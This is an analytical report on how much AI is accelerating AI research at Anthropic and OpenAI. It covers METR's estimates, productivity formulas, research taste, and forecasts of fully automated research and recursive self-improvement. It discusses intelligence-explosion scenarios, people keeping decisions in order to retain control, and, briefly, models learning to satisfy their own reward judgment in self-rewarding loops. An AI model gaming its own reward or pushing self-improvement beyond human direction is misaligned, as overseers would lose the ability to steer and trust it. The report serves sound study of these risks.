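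The overall judgment also takes the interviews and other internal data into account. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team did not fully agree on it. At the low end of the range, 1.3, Anthropic would have made as much progress in the past year as it would have made in about 16 months at its earlier pace. At the high end, 3, it would have made three years' worth.

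#### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It estimates that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but stresses that this is very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, not of the research. Suppose progress used to run at a pace of 1 and now runs at 2. AI would be responsible for 0.8 of the increase, so without it the pace would be 1.2. Progress would then be

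2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

times as fast as it would be without the added help from AI. The same calculation gives about 1.2 at the low end of METR's range and 2.1 at the high end. It assumes that the different causes simply add up. It also leaves out whatever help AI was already giving before October 2025, so AI's total contribution could be larger.

A factor of 1.7 is far below the 12 that staff reported for themselves. Both could be roughly right if AI speeds up some parts of research a lot and others hardly at all. Many of the parts it barely speeds up may still need people.

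### What the index leaves out

The AECI combines scores on well-specified tasks, so it can rise quickly even if models get no better at choosing problems, designing evaluations or deciding whether a surprising result is real.

Epoch's index did not reflect the large gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in how well they did the work of Epoch's staff. Likewise, when one company's models score higher on the index, they could have improved a lot or a little at open-ended research.

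METR says its estimate may be too high, partly because the index focuses on verifiable tasks. It says the estimate may also be too low, because some growth rates appear to have risen further in recent months and the index has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. It is hard to tell which error is larger. METR is less certain how the acceleration carries over to broader and less well-specified tasks.

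The index also has a more basic limitation as a measure of dependence, because it tracks what the company produces and not who produced it. If Anthropic's models improved twice as fast, the scores would be the same whether AI had taken over the researchers' decisions or the same researchers were making the same kinds of decisions and AI was carrying them out more quickly.

### Assistants more than independent researchers

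In interviews, staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous contributions play a smaller part. METR found some signs that autonomous work will matter more soon. According to Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

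This is the clearest evidence that Anthropic still depended on its researchers in October 2026. It comes from people who work with unreleased models every day, and an outside organisation could check what they said against internal data. It is also consistent with the shadow evaluations and Epoch's tests, even though Anthropic's staff were using stronger models than were available to either study.

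But "assistance" covers both a researcher who tells Claude exactly which experiment to run and one who merely approves Claude's plan, as Pistillo and colleagues warned that people tend to do. The finding shows that people are still involved in most of the work, but not how much of the judgment is theirs.

The policy advocate Nathan Calvin wrote that Claude now "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks, in a list of the company's actions that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. If "leads" means that Claude decided how to approach the task, Claude had taken on a substantial share of the decisions, though people still led about three quarters of the work. If it means only that Claude did most of the labour, 26% would be surprisingly low for a company where Claude writes most of the code. Under either meaning, the figure doesn't show who chose the tasks.

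### What outsiders can't check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and the company had the right to remove any non-public information. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted material. In a few cases, Anthropic had also withheld information from METR because it considered the information too sensitive.

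McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that a detailed account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. That is a reasonable concern, since any competitor would value a list of the most effective ways to use AI in research. But Anthropic also had a financial interest in the report's reception, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month.

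The redactions matter especially for the unreleased models. In his review of the assessment, Mowshowitz points out that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. The internal models' scores rule out that explanation. Three of those models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Outsiders can't test the internal models, which makes the strongest evidence of a continuing acceleration the hardest to check.

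METR had internal documents about autonomous research and records of which staff contributed to which advances, but the public version only summarizes them. The documents and records could show whether progress depends on a few people's decisions or whether many researchers with good AI tools could have made the same advances.

METR also looked for bottlenecks, and found no significant limit in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. METR didn't list human judgment separately, though a shortage of it could show up as slower progress on algorithms. METR says that its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and that it isn't confident in its current view. Anthropic redacted the underlying analysis.

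Better access to the evidence would still leave some questions open. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

### The acceleration threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company observes or expects such a speed-up. During 2026, Anthropic went from arguing that its models were below the threshold to saying that it had been met.

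In its August risk report, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR read a private version of the report. In that version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company put its central estimate just below a twofold speed-up and judged that figure more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded twofold. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

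The available data are far too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2, since METR's interval for the index runs from 1.5 to 2.8. A reader told only that the speed-up was below two might have imagined a much smaller number, and METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR judged the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

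In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. After the October assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed.

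Anthropic gave its own answer on 10 November 2026, five days after METR published, saying that it had met the threshold. The statement appeared in an amended S-1, the filing that US companies make before they sell shares to the public. Anthropic cited what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and said that it had not relied on what it had observed from current models.

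Anthropic and METR reached similar conclusions, but METR estimated a speed-up that had already happened, while Anthropic relied partly on a forecast. Neither conclusion implies that the models no longer need researchers. The threshold depends on how fast Anthropic makes progress with AI's help, so the company could cross it while people still made every important decision.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay on 30 November that AI can't yet build its own successor but may be able to soon. He also announced that the company would delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt.

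People have kept these decisions for themselves because they want control, whether or not a model could make them well. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check whether it follows the 14-day rule, and that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work. The rule is also in tension with the company's plans. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concludes that the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that the company says it will lose to its rivals without it.

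### OpenAI's automated researcher

OpenAI has set dates for reducing its dependence on people. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced internal goals of having an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI says it has met the first goal. The Indian Express reports that the company also says it is making strong progress towards the second, which it still expects to meet by March 2028.

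The intern works on well-defined tasks under human direction, so meeting the first goal required less independence than the name might suggest. The company also says that GPT-5.6 Sol helped post-train a smaller model. That is a real contribution to building an AI system, but an agent can do a lot of post-training towards a goal set by people, as A-Evolve-Training did.

The 2028 goal is much more demanding because the system would have to advance deep learning and alignment as a researcher does. The deadline is more than a year away, so OpenAI can't yet be faulted for missing it. But METR's October assessment covered only Anthropic, and no comparable outside study has measured how much OpenAI's researchers still direct the work.

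## How fast can research go while people set direction and judge results?

When AI speeds up only part of a research project, the project still has to wait for the people who do the rest. In computing this is known as Amdahl's law, and Anthropic expects the same logic to apply to organisations. If a share *h* of the work stays at human speed and the rest runs *a* times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / a)

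The table uses *a* = 12 as an illustration. This is roughly the productivity gain that staff using Anthropic's strongest internal model reported in informal Slack polls.

| Share of work at human speed | Speed-up when the rest runs 12 times faster | Limit, however fast the rest runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 30% | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 5% | 7.7 | 20 |

If people keep a share h of the work, research can go at most 1/h times faster, however fast the agents are. When people keep half of the work, agents that are 12 times faster than people already deliver nearly all of the possible gain, but when people keep only 5%, even faster agents could more than double the overall speed again.

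Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used a simplified version of this formula in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). He assumed that automated tasks take no time and that AI could do 25% to 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026, which gives a speed-up of 1.33 to 2 times. He describes his inputs as educated guesses.

### Is direction only a few per cent of the work?

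Anthropic argues that setting direction, the part left to people, is a single-digit percentage of the work. It concludes that progress would keep compounding even if Claude never developed good research taste, because each researcher could direct far more work than before. It adds that ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

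If people kept only 5% of the work, the table suggests that Anthropic would be right about the speed. But the essay gives no measurement to support the single-digit figure, and people also have to judge the results. Suppose that before AI, direction took 5% of a team's time and judging results took 10%, and that agents can now do the other 85% at 12 times the speed. The overall speed-up would then be 4.5 times, compared with 7.7 times if people kept only the 5% for direction.

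The human share may also grow. What matters is how much human work goes into each useful finding, and cheap experiments tempt researchers to run more of them, including less promising ones. If each useful finding now takes *r* times as many experiments, someone has to run and judge all of them:

speed-up = 1 / [0.05 + r(0.10 + 0.85/12)]

With twice as many experiments per finding, the speed-up is 2.6 times, and with three times as many it is 1.8 times. People still spend the same small amount of time setting direction, but the time they spend reading results cancels most of the gain. Anthropic's review queues and surplus of ideas suggest that something like this has already begun.

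AI could also do some of the judging. If a model reliably discarded the right two thirds of the results in the last case, people would have to read only as many as before, and the speed-up would return to 2.8.

### When extra experiments can replace judgement

The formula assumes that human work and AI work are strict complements, meaning that more of one is useless without more of the other. Research probably falls somewhere between this and full substitution, where either could replace the other. A researcher who would have spent an afternoon working out which of five settings was most promising can now have agents try all five. But trying more settings won't fix a wrong goal.

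Economists describe the cases in between with a constant-elasticity formula:

output = [h·x^ρ + (1 − h)·y^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *x* is the amount of work done at human speed and *y* the amount of work that AI speeds up, each relative to its level before AI. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If people move their time to wherever it is most useful, the formula gives

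speed-up = [h + (1 − h)·a^(σ−1)]^(1/(σ−1))

Setting σ to 0 makes the two kinds of work strict complements and gives Amdahl's law again. When σ is 1, the expression becomes a^(1−h), the Cobb-Douglas case. The table again sets *a* to 12.

| Share at human speed | σ = 0 (strict complements) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 (good substitutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 30% | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 8.7 |
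| 5% | 7.7 | 9.5 | 10.6 | 11.5 |

Substitution makes the most difference when people keep a lot of the work. It also raises the limit on how much research can speed up. If people keep half of the work, that limit is 2 times for strict complements and 4 times when the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, and there is no limit once σ reaches 1.

### What an eightfold rise in code implies

In July 2026 Kwa used this formula to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers work. He started from the company's report that each contributor merges eight times as much code as before. He published the analysis through METR but stresses that the conclusions are his own and that some colleagues disagree.

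Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and the other half thinking, writing, running experiments and talking to colleagues. The figure for coding was roughly the median answer from people he asked.

On that assumption, strict complements can't explain an eightfold rise. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week coding and 20 on everything else, and every piece of research needs both in equal measure. If coding became instantaneous, she could spend all 40 hours on the rest and finish twice as much research, which would need only twice as much code.

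Each value of σ above zero implies a different coding speed-up and a different split of the researcher's time.

| σ | Coding speed-up needed for 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Speed-up of the researcher's whole job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The last column hardly changes. If code and other work are close to complements, agents must have made coding extremely fast, which frees a lot of time for everything else. If the two are good substitutes, agents may have sped up coding much less, with researchers now coding almost all day. The stability is partly luck, because the estimate is least sensitive to σ when code output has risen by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4, which is close to 8.

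Kwa thinks it reasonable that coding is less than 23 times faster and that contributors still spend more than 17% of their time on it, which would put σ at 0.5 or above. He also tried a version in which AI speeds up routine code much more than important code, and got a speed-up of 2.3 to 2.7 times. Overall, he estimates a speed-up of about 2.5 times from coding agents alone.

Kwa's non-coding half includes different kinds of work, and σ describes them together, so it doesn't show how well code can replace direction in particular. Extra code may be a good replacement for analysing data by hand but a poor one for deciding what to study.

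#### How much of the new code is useful?

The estimate holds only if a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. In METR's early 2025 trial, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Adjusting for Kwa's central figure of 1.83 would cut the eightfold rise in output to 4.4 times and the researcher's speed-up to about 2 times. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more of the rise than that. AI already wrote most of the code by late 2025, when output was 2.5 times the old level, and he sees little sign that newer models are much wordier, yet output reached 8 times the old level in the second quarter of 2026.

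Some of the code may also do things that hardly matter. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams a project's tasks and redoing a whole statistical analysis for one check. A colleague suggested that, excluding wordiness and low-value code, the increase might be closer to 2.5 times. By Kwa's simplest formula, the speed-up would then be √2.5, or about 1.6 times.

Kwa infers that code must be a fair substitute for other work because researchers wouldn't spend their time on it otherwise. In an online reply to the analysis, one reader thought it at least as plausible that they spend their time badly, or on something other than research. Much of the new code could be for products such as Claude Code, which help the company win customers but do little for research. Staff may also write more code because it is a visible sign of productivity.

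Another reader, who builds software with agents, said the main bottleneck was now product ideas. The team could test more ideas, and more cheaply, but found good ones about as often as before. This is what we would expect if testing ideas and coming up with good ones were strict complements.

Strict complements fit Anthropic's figure only if at least three quarters of the new code is padding or waste. That seems like a lot, but nobody outside the company can rule it out. One reply proposed an easy test: have AI delete every unnecessary line from samples of human and AI code, then compare how much is left.

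### Experiments need chips as well as people

Even a researcher who plans and codes instantly has to wait for experiments to run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs. The other 90% went to experiments, meaning training that did not directly produce a released model.

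To allow for this, Kwa borrows a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

research speed = (researchers' speed)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

"Researchers' speed" is a demanding measure here. Redwood Research describes one way to read a claim of fourfold productivity, which is that the company would be just as happy without the AI if its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour.

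With the same chips, researchers who worked 2.83 times as fast would make research only 1.77 times as fast. They would have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of research, and working 12 times as fast would multiply the pace by 3.9. The human bottleneck from the first table lowers these figures further. If people kept 50%, 30% or 5% of the work and the rest were done 12 times as fast, research would go 1.4, 1.8 or 3.1 times as fast, respectively.

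In his February model, Kwa gives labour even less weight, between 12% and 35% of the total. As AI takes over tasks in that model, the people it frees move to the remaining tasks. Adding people to a job usually helps less than having the same people work faster, because some steps have to wait for others. At 99% automation, each remaining task would get 100 times as much human labour, but with the same chips and algorithms, research would go only about 1.6 to 5 times as fast. A similar limit might apply to AI researchers. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that limits on parallel work could delay runaway progress even after companies fully automate research.

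Nobody knows how well labour can replace compute in AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. The two were highly substitutable in one version of their model, but close to strict complements in another that accounted for the growing size of leading experiments. If the second version is right, a shortage of compute would soon hold back faster researchers.

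However, companies keep adding chips, and Kwa estimates that their supply grows about threefold a year. In Greenblatt's formula, that growth makes research 1.6 times as fast each year even if nobody works any faster. Some of the speed that outsiders attribute to AI researchers could therefore come from the added chips.

#### Better choices stretch the same chips

A system that reaches the same result with half the chip-hours has effectively doubled its experiment compute. The best model in TasteVal was 2.3 times as efficient as the human experts. If that held across all of a company's research, Greenblatt's formula would give a gain of 2.3^0.45, or about 1.5. Better choices also leave people fewer results to read, which eases the human bottleneck.

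The gain applies only within a chosen problem, because answering an unimportant question efficiently may not speed up progress at all.

### Research taste in a leading forecast

The best-known attempt to put all of this into one model is AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The model first simulates the automation of coding, then the automation of research taste, and finally what happens once AI systems do all of the research. Its central relationship is

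research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Throughput is the rate at which a company runs experiments, and it depends on coding labour and chips. Taste is the average value of each experiment, so doubling it has the same effect as running twice as many experiments of the old quality. The group's definition of taste covers setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. A single number represents all three, so evidence about any one of them affects the combined estimate.

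In the 2025 version, a researcher at about the 99.9th percentile got 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as a typical researcher. AI taste improves as models become more capable, and AI systems replace the researchers whose taste they surpass. A company's taste is the average across the remaining humans and the AI systems. Replacing researchers has a small effect at first, because the first to be replaced have the weakest taste, and a larger effect once AI overtakes the best researchers.

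Kwa has questioned whether an average can represent the few people who set direction for everyone else. If a research leader decides what hundreds of colleagues work on, that leader's taste could matter far more than it does in the model, and AI would have to match it before the company got much of the benefit.

#### What happens when taste improves slowly

Once AI has automated coding, further improvements in coding matter less and less, because the project is short of chips for experiments. Progress then depends on how fast AI's research taste improves and how fast the easier ideas run out, since each advance gives the next AI system better taste but uses up some of those ideas. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of the speed-up from AI takes less time than the last, even with no new chips.

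In the median case in December 2025, taste lost this race, and each doubling took 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations the doublings got faster. Suppose the first doubling takes a year:

| | Time for the first five doublings |
|---|---|
| Each takes 20% longer than the last (median case) | about 7.4 years |
| Each takes the same time | 5 years |
| Each takes 30% less time (about the pace assumed in *AI 2027*) | about 2.8 years |

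These rates leave out new chips and better coding. The full model includes both, so progress can continue even when taste improves too slowly to sustain the acceleration on its own. But in some simulations it stalls until the company gets more computing power.

The AI Futures Project released the latest version of its model in mid-2026. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, raised his estimate of AI taste's rate of improvement by about a tenth and his ratio of top to typical researchers from 3.7 to 4. These changes make very fast progress more likely, but the model also now simulates the training runs that a company needs before it can benefit from better software, which makes it less likely. The 38% figure predates this version.

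Lifland raised his estimates because of an evaluation by P-Zero Research. In its preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on tasks whose outcomes are easy to verify. This is a good reason to expect AI to choose experiments better, but weaker evidence that it will set direction better. The model covers both abilities with one parameter, so if AI gets better at experiments much faster than at picking problems, the model will predict too much acceleration for as long as picking problems is the bottleneck.

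### Many explanations fit the same measured speed

To compare these models with what has happened so far, we can take METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic and use the formulas above to calculate how much of the work would have to remain at human speed.

| Assumptions | Human-speed share if the rest runs 4 times faster | If it runs 12 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Strict complements, chips not a limit | 37% | 48% |
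| Some substitution (σ = 1), chips not a limit | 54% | 74% |
| Strict complements, same number of chips | 8% | 25% |
| Some substitution (σ = 1), same number of chips | 16% | 53% |

The same measurement fits anything from 8% to 74%, so it is consistent both with Anthropic's view that people keep only a small share of the work and with people doing most of it. The match is also rough because the 1.9 figure measures benchmark progress, not the speed of research.

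If people keep 48% of the work and AI can't replace any of it, even infinitely fast agents would raise the speed only from 1.9 to 2.1. But if people keep 8% and chips are the other constraint, faster agents could raise it to about 4.

The acceleration might also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt", in which AI improves only some training methods. Suppose two processes each account for half of the training cost. If AI cuts the cost of one almost to zero, training becomes at most twice as efficient, and then progress stalls until someone improves the other. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, such as in making models run faster, and less with new model designs, which take many resources to test. People might therefore keep doing the parts of the research that will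 matter most later on.

A single measure of research speed also doesn't show whether AI progress is amplifying itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* compares how strongly better AI speeds up research with how quickly further progress gets harder. In the paper's analysis, progress can be rapid even when this feedback is too weak to amplify itself, for example because research was productive to begin with. The feedback can also become strong enough to amplify itself before any acceleration is visible.

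Cunningham and colleagues made a first attempt to estimate whether the industry has crossed the threshold. They calculate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for acceleration to sustain itself without more people or chips. They estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, though they think it has been rising. The 9% figure relies on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, so it shares their weaknesses. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's nine authors call the calibration very loose and say the least certain link is how much model improvements speed up algorithmic progress.

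### Why productivity trials became hard to run

Randomised trials could replace some of these guesses with measurements. In METR's trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks, and whether they could use AI on each task was decided at random. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

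METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for those ten (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new recruits (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR (2026) considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved.

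The main difficulty was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which would often be the tasks where AI helps most. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably deterred some developers who might otherwise have accepted working without AI.

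The time developers spent on a task had become harder to measure because they worked on other things while their agents ran. Some also chose different tasks, or did them to a different standard, when they could use AI.

One alternative is to study records of people's normal work. In a prototype, METR (2026) took 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own technical staff in January 2026 and had a language model estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Compared with the time people had spent, the savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. But people choose which tasks to give Claude, and they might never have done some of them by hand. In the first formula, this method estimates *a* for the tasks that AI already does, but not *h*, the share left to people.

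Neither approach covers the choice of research questions, which someone has usually made before the trial or transcript begins. METR is considering other designs, including short, intensive trials with better pay and studies of how people spend their time.

AI companies could publish data that would narrow the possibilities without revealing their methods. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the cost of running AI agents in research. They ask companies to report how their research spending divides between staff, experiments and running agents, and what share of technical advances AI produced. Records of how researchers spend their time would also help. Kwa calculates that σ is close to 1 if Anthropic's researchers still spend about half their time coding, but closer to 0.5 if coding has fallen to a sixth of their time. The lower value would mean that the work AI can't yet do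 is holding them back much more.

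## How soon might AI systems supply direction and evaluation themselves?

People limit the speed of AI research only while it depends on them. Several forecasters expect AI systems to take over most of what people still contribute within about two years. Others think human judgement will be needed for much longer.

### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028. He told Axios that he was following a technological trend that would, if anything, speed up. His forecast is for full recursive self-improvement, so it covers direction as well as labour.

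Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives an earlier date. In his extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) are more tentative in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include Clark, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, and the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They report that some extrapolations show AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028, and they think people should take the possibility of full automation within a few years seriously.

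In the July podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin also quotes Paul Christiano, an AI researcher working on governance for the US government. Christiano wrote in a personal capacity that timelines of one to four years fit existing trends. Part of his reasoning was that he no longer saw strong quantitative signs that transformative AI was further away.

| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Date |
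|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Kwa | February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research | About 2032 |
| Paul Christiano | March 2026 | Transformative AI | One to four years fits the trends |
| Jack Clark | May 2026 | A model fully trains its successor | Over 60% likely by the end of 2028 |
| Rob Wiblin | July 2026 | Fully automated AI research | Imaginable in 2027, plausible in 2028, but possibly the mid-2030s |
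| Chan, Winter and colleagues | September 2026 | AI automates months-long research projects | Mid-2028 |
| Benjamin Todd | By November 2026 | Near full automation at Anthropic | Plausibly the end of 2027 |

The events differ in how much direction people would still give. A person could still choose a months-long project for an agent to complete, but in Clark's forecast people would have nothing left to choose.

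Todd's forecast shows how much the predicted date depends on the measure. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, Anthropic reports that Claude completed 1% of the company's research work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. The 26% is probably the figure Nathan Calvin described as work Claude "leads". A straight line through the two points reaches 50% in January 2027 and 100% in November 2027, which is close to Todd's date for near full automation. An S-shaped (logistic) curve through the same points reaches 50% by the start of October 2026 and passes 90% in January 2027.

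Two data points are too few to show which curve is right, but the definition is a bigger problem. It includes high-level human supervision, so Claude could reach 100% while people still chose every project and decided what the results meant.

Earlier forecasts give some support to both sides. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected the large acceleration it found. The boldest forecasts haven't come true either. Anthropic had predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027, and in November 2025 Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicted that this would be clearly proven false by mid-2027. With weeks to go before 2027, Anthropic's chief executive says AI can't yet build its own successor.

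### Is judgement just another skill?

Anthropic suggests that models may acquire research taste as they did other abilities they once lacked, such as explaining why a joke is funny or working out what another person believes. Models' judgement has also improved on existing measures. Newer Claude models suggested better next steps in research sessions that had gone off course, and the best models in TasteVal now choose experiments more efficiently than experts.

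Those results concern choices within a project. There is no comparable trend for choosing which project to pursue, and in August 2026 most models did no better than chance at predicting which research proposals experts would prefer. The pattern Anthropic describes may well continue, but it does not indicate when AI systems might supply direction and evaluation themselves.

Anthropic also argues that most progress needs little taste, since it comes from scaling something up and fixing what breaks. AI research also has features that make it easier to automate than most work. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that it is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success. AI companies also have detailed records of how their staff do this research, and a strong commercial reason to automate it.

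However, incremental work isn't always well specified. Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, makes this objection in *Lossy self-improvement*, published in his newsletter Interconnects. He estimates that over 90% of the challenge in post-training is getting the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else. An agent can raise one score by trial and error, but the best researchers combine many ideas and track many measures at once. Someone has to decide how much of one ability to give up for another.

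Lambert compares the current excitement with the great interest in AutoML during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022. AutoML tried to automate the design of machine-learning models, but it never changed his job. He expects language models to do more than AutoML did, though not enough to replace top researchers soon. The comparison has a weakness, because AutoML mostly searched through options that people had listed, while current agents can change those options by writing new code.

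Companies could also give agents dozens of scores instead of one. This would help with side effects that someone has thought to measure, but the agents would still need weights for the scores, and the best agent-built evaluator in *EvalResearchBench* got its weights wrong.

### Training a model to choose well

Developers have improved models' coding and mathematics with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the attempts, and training reinforces whatever led to success. Wiblin reports that METR and others have found that the density of feedback is perhaps the best predictor of where AI will improve fastest.

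Two kinds of test illustrate the difference. OpenAI's GDPval contains well-scoped tasks from 44 professions. When it came out in September 2025, the best models beat human professionals on about 40% of them. By July 2026, graders preferred the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, although AI graders had by then replaced human ones. Andon Labs put models in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's AI manager hired two baristas and arranged an electricity supply, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them. Within two months, the café's bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000.

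Running a café isn't research, and many new cafés lose money under human managers. The San Francisco shop is more relevant because its AI manager coped with daily operations but put almost no thought into long-term strategy, the part of a manager's job closest to setting research direction. Both shops used models from the first half of 2026.

Feedback on direction is scarce because each project produces only one outcome, often after months, and that outcome depends partly on luck. Suppose one way of picking projects leads to a useful result 30% of the time and another 20% of the time. A study would need about 290 projects picked each way to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A researcher who finishes three projects a year would complete only 120 in a 40-year career.

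But this calculation also supports the best reply to the argument. People do acquire research taste, so they can't be learning it only by counting successes and failures. They also learn from partial results, from working out why something failed, and from colleagues who tell them an idea is dull. All of this feedback is noisy and some is wrong. A model might learn in the same way, by developing its own sense of which work is promising and correcting it against occasional real outcomes. Companies can also have agents run hundreds of small projects at once and record every step, which no human researcher can do.

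Published research may already contain some useful feedback. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues found that models could predict which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than experts. This is a form of judgement, but its value depends on whether the benchmarks measure something worth improving.

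The reply has two weaknesses. A model that relies on its own judgment of quality between outcomes may learn to satisfy that judgment, as happened in self-rewarding loops. Models also get most of their early training by predicting text that people wrote, so they see the results of other people's choices without making any themselves. Practice in choosing projects and seeing the results would probably have to come later in training and would take a lot of computing time.

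Training AI systems on checkable tasks might also improve their judgement on tasks that nobody can check. If this spillover is strong, companies can get systems that are better at directing research by continuing to train them on code and mathematics. If it is weak, the systems could be superhuman at programming but mediocre at overseeing research. Wiblin considers the size of the spillover one of the main points of disagreement between people who expect superintelligence in 2028 and people who think it is 15 years or more away. He has seen no published measurement of it, although AI companies may have private ones.

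### Is the gap growing?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but object that most evaluations of progress towards recursive self-improvement use tasks where success is easy to verify. The essay, published on 10 November, announces STABL, a non-profit that will study AI progress and the bottlenecks that affect its impact on society.

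Kapoor and colleagues' main evidence on research is the pair of papers that expert reviewers rejected in the shadow evaluations. Those results support a wide gap in mid-2026, but two papers from one period can't show that it is growing. Wiblin argues that growth is hard to establish at all because clean and messy tasks have no common scale, so it isn't clear what it would mean for a model to get 20% better at one and 10% better at the other. Epoch AI's tests on its own work give some evidence against a growing gap, since the best Claude model's average score rose sharply between October and November. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations regularly with better models and harnesses, which should provide the data over time that their claim needs.

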